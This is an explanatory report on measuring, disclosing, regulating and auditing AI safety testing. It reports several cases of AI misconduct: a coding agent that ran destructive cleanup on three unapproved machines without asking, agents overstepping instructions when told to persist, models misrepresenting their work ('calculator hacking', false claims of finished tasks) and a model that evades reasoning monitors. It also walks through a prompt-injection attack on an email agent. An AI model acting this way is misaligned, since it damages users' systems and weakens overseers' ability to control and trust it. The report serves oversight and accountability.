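GPT-5.6 Sol's test results varied with these choices. In OpenAI's prompt-injection tests, the model resisted nearly every attack that arrived through connected apps but only 91% of those that arrived through web search and other tools, although the latter attacks were also stronger. As a coding agent, it was more likely to overstep its instructions when they emphasised persistence. A company that tells its agent to keep going until the job is done may therefore have a riskier product than one that doesn't.

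Deployments also differ in their filters. OpenAI ran many of its safety tests on the model alone, without the filters used in ChatGPT, and a company that runs an open-weight model may use no filters.

### A chatbot and an email agent

Suppose an insurance company uses the same model to build a chatbot for its website and an agent that handles email for its staff.

| | Website chatbot | Email agent |
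|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Customers' questions and the company's help pages | Every email that staff receive, including from strangers |
| What it can do | Write an answer | Search files and send email |
| Likely attacker | The person typing | Anyone who knows a staff address |
| Serious failure | Telling a customer that a policy covers a loss when it doesn't | Sending customers' medical records to an attacker |
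| Useful test | Questions about real policies, with claims staff checking the answers | Emails containing hidden instructions, sent to a copy of the mail system |

Suppose also that the model follows the hidden instructions in one malicious email out of 1,000, and that staff receive 5,000 malicious emails a month. The agent will follow the instructions in about five of them. The chatbot will follow none, because it doesn't read email. If staff must approve every outgoing message and catch four out of five harmful ones, about one attack a month will succeed.

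The vendor could have measured the rate of one in 1,000, but only the insurance company can find out how many malicious emails arrive and how carefully its staff check the agent's messages. Some of the vendor's work applies to both products, so the company doesn't need to repeat tests of whether the model knows how to make a biological weapon, for example.

### What agent developers disclose

Outsiders know little about how companies test the products they build on models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the best survey and covers 30 widely used agents. The researchers searched public documents for 45 items of information on each agent, as of the end of 2025, then gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries.

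The 2025 AI Agent Index found no internal safety results for 25 of its 30 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also make the underlying model. No company that built an agent on another company's model had published a card for it, although nearly all the agents in the index run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

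Business agents had the largest gaps, with 66% of safety items blank, compared with 44% for chat products. A blank doesn't prove that a company did no testing. The researchers didn't test the agents themselves, only four developers sent substantive comments, and a company may share results privately with customers.

Some gaps in testing arise because nobody controls the whole product. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, lets its customers build their own agents with Breeze. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot can't foresee every use and its customers can't inspect the model. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tried to break into Breeze, but it doesn't publish the method or the results. The test also couldn't cover agents that customers set up afterwards.

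### Singapore's pilot

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot gives a closer view of how companies test finished products. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the pilot in February 2025 and paired 17 organisations that had built AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Under the rules described in the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to be in use or about to be, the tester had to come from outside the organisation, and the tests had to cover the whole application as well as the model.

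The participants came from Singapore and eight other places and worked in ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Twelve of the applications were for an organisation's own staff and five were for outside users. A person was involved in the application's work in twelve cases.

According to the AI Verify Foundation, testers rarely found ready-made sets of test questions useful, except to check applications with outside users for harmful content. Most wrote questions for the specific application, and many added red teaming or simulations of unusual cases. Deciding what to test was difficult because the risks depended on the application. For example, a hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than an office help desk.

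The pilot also found that checking only the final answer may not be enough. Some applications look up documents before the model writes anything, so a wrong answer can come from a bad search or from a bad summary of the right document. Testers need to check each step to find out which one failed. Most testers used people, AI judges or both to grade the results, and the report warns that AI judges need careful design and human review.

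These lessons make comparison harder, because if every application needs its own questions, a bank's score and a hospital's score measure different things. Two hospitals that use AI to summarise patients' notes could still share a test. The AI Verify Foundation has since drafted voluntary guidelines covering four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks, and attacks. If companies reported their tests under shared headings like these, readers would at least see which risks a company had left out.

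The pilot's own effort figures are too vague to compare. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* advertises more than 100 participants and "hundreds of hours". A total of 340 hours would average 20 per application, while 850 would average 50. The pilot also doesn't show how much testing is typical, since organisations that let outsiders test their products are probably more careful than most. A successor, the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), has continued to match companies with testers since July 2025.

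### Replaying real conversations

Tests written for one application are expensive, and their authors may not foresee how people will use it. OpenAI has developed another approach, called deployment simulation, which estimates how often a new model will misbehave by giving it real conversations from an older one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

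1. Choose recent conversations at random and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have an AI judge count each known kind of misbehaviour, which gives a forecast of its rate.
5. After release, run the same judge on real conversations and compare the result with the forecast.

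OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would break the company's rules on harassment in about 8.6 of every 100,000 answers. This figure doesn't account for filters outside the model, so users should see fewer violations.

OpenAI reported that forecasts of this kind were off by a median factor of 1.2. If that error applied to the harassment figure, the true rate would be between about 7 and 10 per 100,000 turns. But half the categories had larger errors, and OpenAI measured the error on the older GPT-5.5, by comparing a replay of its conversations with its original answers. That comparison shows how realistic the replay was, but not whether the forecast for GPT-5.6 was right, because people may use a new model differently. For misaligned behaviour, such as claiming to have finished work the model hadn't done, the median error was a factor of 1.5.

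Williams and colleagues tested real forecasts on GPT-5.4, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among those whose rates changed by at least half, the method usually predicted correctly whether the rate would rise or fall, and did so much better than OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. But assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser to do sums but presents this as a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2.

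Models are also less likely to recognise replays as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the replayed ones and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, far below its rate for conventional tests.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions have effects, and a replay must not, for example, delete real files. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the tools, using a copy of the original files and records of what the tools returned before. In a trial with 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, a judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 42%.

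The staff sessions also included failures that a test of chat answers would miss. In one case, a user gave GPT-5.6 Sol permission to delete three remote machines. When it couldn't find them, it ran destructive cleanup on three others without asking. OpenAI warns that its rates for staff use don't directly measure safety for outside customers, who use the model differently.

### Privacy and blind spots

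A replay requires reading people's conversations, even if only a machine reads them. OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations only from users who allow it to use their data to improve models. It removed identifying information automatically and published only totals. Williams and colleagues also excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from business subscriptions and other companies' products.

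These exclusions protect users, but they leave out most of the deployments that this comparison is about. The forecasts are for ChatGPT, and the insurance company's chatbot might have a very different rate. If its customers had agreed, the company could replay its own conversations with its own instructions and filters. Two insurers that used the same judge could then compare their rates without showing each other any conversations.

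Outsiders can also replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which was collected in 2023 and 2024 from people who shared their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use WildChat to compare several vendors, but the researchers tested it only on OpenAI's models, and it may suit those models better because the conversations came from ChatGPT.

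The method's main weakness is detecting rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the detection limit at about one in 200,000 messages. Past conversations also contain few examples of future attacks or of uses that only a more capable model makes possible. The replay covers a single answer, so it can miss harm that builds up over the course of a conversation.

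Some of the judges also need to read the model's written reasoning to detect deception, and this method may become less reliable. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model evades this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra did in some tests.

### What to divide by

AI products have no common unit like the mile, so the measure of exposure has to fit the kind of product.

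| Measure | Best use | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers per 100,000 turns | Chatbots with short exchanges | Many harmless turns can hide harm that builds up over a long chat |
| Failures per conversation | Chatbots that answer one question at a time | A conversation can last one message or several hours |
| Failures per agent task | Agents that do similar jobs | One task may be a calendar entry and another a day of programming |
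| Failures per action, such as an email sent | Agents with the same tools | It misses harm from failing to act |
| Successful attacks per attempt | Products that attract attackers | It depends on the attackers' skill, and many attempts go unnoticed |
| Testing hours per release | One product over time | Releases differ in size, and a company can split one into several |
| Testing hours per change | Products that change often | A reworded greeting counts as much as access to payments |

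Suppose the insurer's chatbot gives 40 harmful answers in 2 million turns, and its email agent makes 40 harmful mistakes in 50,000 tasks. If each conversation has eight turns, the chatbot fails in 16 of every 100,000 conversations, while the agent fails in 80 of every 100,000 tasks, a rate five times higher. But if each task involves 40 actions, the agent fails twice per 100,000 actions, the same as the chatbot's rate per 100,000 turns.

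Neither figure shows which product does more harm, since leaking medical records is worse than giving a rude answer. The insurer would learn more by comparing its agent with another company's email agent, using the same denominator and counting serious failures separately.

A list of incidents can't support even that comparison without a denominator. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour over six months. A company that published 12 reports might have a worse model, more users or better monitoring.

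Effort per release can also mislead when companies release at different rates. A company that spends 1,200 hours on one release a year reports four times as many hours per release as a company that spends 300 hours on each of six, but the second company does 600 more hours of testing over the year. Whether the second company's testing is enough depends on how much each release changed.

### Testing over a product's life

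A figure published on launch day soon goes out of date. Between 9 July and 26 October 2026, OpenAI published safety results for new or updated models at least six times, including in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and, less than three weeks later, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

A model's name may not identify which version someone tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, says that "GPT-5.6 Sol" now refers to a newer version in ChatGPT than in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Scores can also vary considerably between versions that share a name. The same document reports that the original GPT-5.5 Instant gave acceptable answers to 84% of a set of difficult prompts about sexual content, compared with 99% for the May version and 97% for the June version.

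A new use of an unchanged model can also need fresh testing. OpenAI added an appendix to its GPT-6 Astra card 26 days after publication to cover always-on agents called dots, which run on the same model. Customers can also change a deployment by switching models. Nine of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index let users choose between models from different vendors, so a customer may switch to one that the agent's developer tested less.

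The insurer's email agent shows why the dates of testing matter as much as the total:

| Month | Change | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| January | Launch | 300 hours |
| April | The vendor updates the model | 10 hours, repeating the January tests |
| June | The agent gains access to payments | 80 hours of new attacks |
| September | Staff no longer approve outgoing email | None |

The year's testing totals 390 hours, 300 of which came before any of the changes. September's change removes the check that stopped four attacks out of five, so successful attacks could rise from one a month to five. A buyer who saw only the total would have no reason to ask about the September change.

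Tests before and after a change can also give different results. In August, the new GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable answers 90% of the time on a simulated test about self-harm, compared with 97% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers when it tried the new model with real users, and said it would investigate the difference. Both results could be right, because the simulated conversations were deliberately difficult.

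Monitoring after release can supply the failure counts that launch tests lack. OpenAI checks for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use GPT-6 Astra with tools. A smaller company could check a random sample of its agent's tasks each month and repeat its attack tests after any change to what the agent can read or do, or to who approves its actions. The company could then compare each version's failure rate and testing hours with those of a similar product.

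## Who requires testing figures, and who checks them?

The main laws on advanced AI in the European Union, California and New York don't require companies to publish how many hours they spent on safety testing. The EU's rules come closest, because companies that follow them must describe their evaluators' resources to a regulator. California and New York require public reports, but with less detail about testing.

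### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires vendors of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons. Vendors can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The lead drafters of its safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 vendors would have these duties.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a vendor that has signed the Code to give a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules for these models. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. It must describe the access and other resources the vendor gave to its own evaluation teams and to independent outside evaluators. The outside evaluators can send their part directly to the AI Office.

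Resources include time, computing, staff and engineering support, but the Code gives a figure only for time. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods, not as a strict minimum, so a vendor could argue that a shorter evaluation was long enough. Computing budgets and staffing only have to be "adequate".

The Code calls for a description of these resources but doesn't specify units. One vendor might report 2,000 GPU hours while another writes that its team had ample computing power. The AI Office would have to ask the second vendor for a number before it could compare the two.

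Vendors must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. They must use qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe, or they searched early and found nobody suitable. A vendor that doesn't use an outside evaluator must explain which exception applies.

The public may see very little of this. Vendors publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but it doesn't have to include the evaluators' time or computing resources.

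### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires vendors of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report. A large vendor's report must cover assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" (Mayer Brown, 2025). Vendors with revenue below $500 million face lighter requirements, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

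"Extent" could mean a number of days or a number of organisations, but the law doesn't specify either. According to the committee's analysis (2025), the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A large vendor could probably comply by naming its outside testers and summarising their work. It could also report that it had none, since the law doesn't require outside testing.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that a system card satisfies California's disclosure law if it contains the required information. Vendors can redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to ZwillGen. Large vendors must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

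According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed amendments to New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same transparency reports as California, so it will add no new figures on testing effort. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes one difference, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will oversee the law.

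New York's original RAISE bill would have made large vendors hire outside auditors to verify their compliance. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that neither New York's final law nor California's contains an audit requirement, although California's AI policy working group had recommended one.

| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
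|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' time | Description; 20 business days given as an example | Not specified |
| Computing and staff | Description | Not specified |
| Outside testers | Their access and resources, and why the vendor chose them | The extent of their involvement |
| Test records | At least five samples per relevant evaluation | Not specified |
| Who receives the details | The AI Office | The public, with redactions |

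### The bills before Congress

The United States has no federal law requiring these reports. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary vetting of advanced models, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would go further. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to assess vendors' practices and how vendors respond to the risks they find. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Representative Jay Obernolte, one of the bill's sponsors, hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a vote in December.

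By mid-September, the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It would require vendors of the most capable models to publish information about them and submit to review by independent organisations. Saxena also reports that the office of Representative Lori Trahan, another sponsor, says the bill would federalise the safety laws for such models in California, New York and Illinois. Federal rules could then replace the state transparency reports.

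WLRN describes three other proposals that deal less directly with testing:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require vendors of advanced systems to maintain ways of suspending them or shutting them down.
- The Stop Rogue AI Act, announced in September but not yet introduced, would ask NIST to develop ways to discover and control AI agents.
- A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned to introduce would permanently ban companies from developing superintelligence.

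Vendors would find it harder to invent or inflate testing figures if the FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors could see their testing records. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

### Europe's enforcers

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand technical documents, run its own evaluations and order a vendor to make corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

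The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set of formal requests covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission didn't name the companies that received the requests. A vendor can be fined for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and the AI Office can run its own tests on the model if the answers are insufficient.

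The evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's lead drafters had backed a call for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. Even 100 people would struggle to repeat every vendor's tests, so the unit would have to choose which figures to check.

Insiders can help the AI Office choose what to check. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the Office's anonymous channel for engineers, contractors and others with a professional connection to a vendor. A tester who knew that a Model Report overstated the time spent on an evaluation could report this and answer follow-up questions without giving a name. A separate channel lets companies that build products on another vendor's model complain about that vendor.

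### How to check a figure

An auditor needs records that the vendor made for another purpose, because a vendor can easily write a false total but would find it harder to fake every invoice and computer log to match. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine samples of testing logs, check records of how the company allocated its computing, and repeat some of the company's evaluations. The other comparisons in the table are illustrations.

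| Figure | What an auditor could check | What the check would leave uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person-hours | Timesheets, payments to contractors and logins to testing tools | How much of the time went on useful probing |
| GPU hours | Records of computing jobs | Whether each job was safety testing or other research |
| Number of tests | A random sample from the full log | Whether the vendor left tests out of the log |
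| Test results | A rerun of some of the tests | How the model behaves in situations nobody tested |

The size of the sample matters. Suppose a vendor reports 30,000 tests, but 5% of the records describe tests that never took place. An auditor who examines five records at random has only a 23% chance of picking a false one:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

With 59 records, the chance rises to 95%. The Code's five samples are meant to help the AI Office interpret results and would be a weak check on a vendor's test count. The auditor should also draw the sample, because a vendor that chose its own "random" records could avoid the false ones.

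An auditor who samples records from the log can't find tests that the vendor left out. If a vendor ran 40 evaluations and recorded only the 30 with good results, every record in the log would be genuine. Computing records can expose the gap. For example, if they show 5,000 GPU hours of testing jobs and the log accounts for 2,000, the auditor can ask about the other 3,000.

The auditor also has to confirm that the vendor tested the model it sells. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models, which could reveal a difference.

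These checks establish whether a figure is true, but they can't make it comparable with another vendor's, because testers may have spent the reported hours on near-copies of the same request.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and access | What an auditor could certify | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
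|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | A few weeks to a few months; mainly black-box access and some internal information | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between the company's documents and its practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: Moderate | At least several months; grey-box access, sampled logs, computing records and interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's evaluations and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
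| 3: High | Several years; white-box access and continuous monitoring | The company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: Very high | Continuous; full access, including hardware and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

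At level 1, auditors mostly accept the vendor's statements without checking them, so they could reach a sound conclusion about the model without confirming how many hours the vendor spent testing it. Only at level 2 and above would auditors have the records to check an effort figure properly.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 was achievable immediately and recommended it as a baseline for all vendors of leading models. They recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, but the group thought heavy investment might make them possible in 2027.

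An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks when a vendor changes its model. Keeping up with OpenAI's new and updated models from July to October 2026 would have taken at least six level 1 audits. Six would have cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million, a small expense for a leading vendor but far too much for a small company with one chatbot. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each audit so that its findings expire when the facts behind them change.

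### Standards for evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency when its members test a vendor's model. It covers the terms on which evaluators work, so a test that meets it could still be short or badly designed. Bak-Coleman considers the standard's check on evaluators' jobs too narrow.

The EU Code defines independence more broadly. An outside evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the vendor and must reach its conclusions free from the vendor's control. But the definition leaves open how much paid work creates financial dependence. A testing company can afford to lose a vendor that provides 5% of its income but may not survive losing one that provides 60%.

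Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial ties and to observe a waiting period when they move between a vendor and an auditor. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading vendors pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would help start. Pooling the money would make evaluators less likely to lose a contract over an unfavorable report, but vendors could still influence them by controlling who received grants.

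Someone also has to check the evaluators. Partnership on AI recommends that professional associations vet applicants, investigate complaints and remove members who break the rules. It also suggests they consider requiring members to give them access to client information for oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. The non-profit could withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation, whereas a voluntary group of evaluators can't discipline an organisation that never joined.

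### Too little time and computing

Outside evaluators may be independent and skilled but still lack the resources to test a model properly. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days with a model before release, down from weeks. Many had to share one connection with other testers, and its limit on requests kept them from running large evaluations in time.

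Tests have also become more expensive. OpenAI's *Trustworthy third party evaluations* describes how evaluators used to ask a model a question and judge its answer, whereas current models use tools and work through many steps. Each step uses computing power, which adds to the cost.

Some tests need expensive materials too. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Ten would cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone ran the test. Canal said he would also be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments for them.

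Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said the short testing periods and limited access result from evaluators' dependence on vendors. Vendors give access voluntarily, he told Axios, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." A legal right to access would reduce that pressure. The EU Code provides part of this by requiring vendors to give outside evaluators adequate time and computing, but vendors still choose the evaluators.

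The Code hasn't ended short evaluations of leading models. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the month after EU enforcement began. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke the Code, because the 20 days are only an example and other evaluators may have had longer.

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that testing before public release can come too late, because a dangerous model could cause harm during training or internal tests. Testing earlier would also ease the rush before launch, though evaluators would need access to the models that vendors guard most closely.

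### What staff can tell evaluators

Outside evaluators also depend on a vendor's staff to explain how it tested a model. Level 2 audits include staff interviews, which reveal less if employees are afraid to speak or aren't sure what they can share.

The EU Code's examples of a healthy risk culture at a vendor include telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks. New York's original RAISE bill would also have protected whistleblowers, but lawmakers removed those protections, according to MultiState.

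Protection for people who report to a regulator may not cover an employee who talks to a private evaluator. Companies also have good reason to control sensitive information, since a leaked jailbreak or security flaw could help attackers. Vendors could reduce the uncertainty by writing down what employees may tell an evaluator and protecting those who follow those rules.

### Public or confidential reports

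Public reports let anyone find mistakes. For example, readers of Anthropic's system card could correct news reports about the company's bounty hours. A regulator with 36 evaluators might not have noticed the error, or might have had no reason to tell anyone.

A vendor that expects rivals, journalists and lawyers to read a report has a reason to leave out embarrassing figures. If one vendor publishes that its testers found 40 serious failures and another publishes nothing, the first may look worse. A confidential report removes that disadvantage. Refineries can similarly record minor weaknesses frankly because they keep those indicators internal. A confidential report can also include working jailbreaks that nobody should publish.

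A vendor may not be candid even in confidence, especially with a body that can fine it. It might be more open with a body such as UK AISI, which has no regulations to enforce. But UK AISI also can't demand access, and Anthropic left it out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1. The AI Office can demand answers, though a vendor's lawyers will probably review them carefully.

Confidential reporting also weakens accountability to the public. Buyers can't tell whether the AI Office found a Model Report convincing, or whether anyone read it closely. Brundage and colleagues recommend publishing a summary or redacted version of each audit and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The summary would state the audit's scope, level of assurance and conclusions.

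The same division could work for effort figures. A vendor could publish its person-hours, GPU hours and number of outside testers, and give the auditor the logs and the details of unfixed failures. The auditor would then state publicly which figures it had checked and how. If the vendor withheld the records behind a figure, the auditor could state that publicly too.
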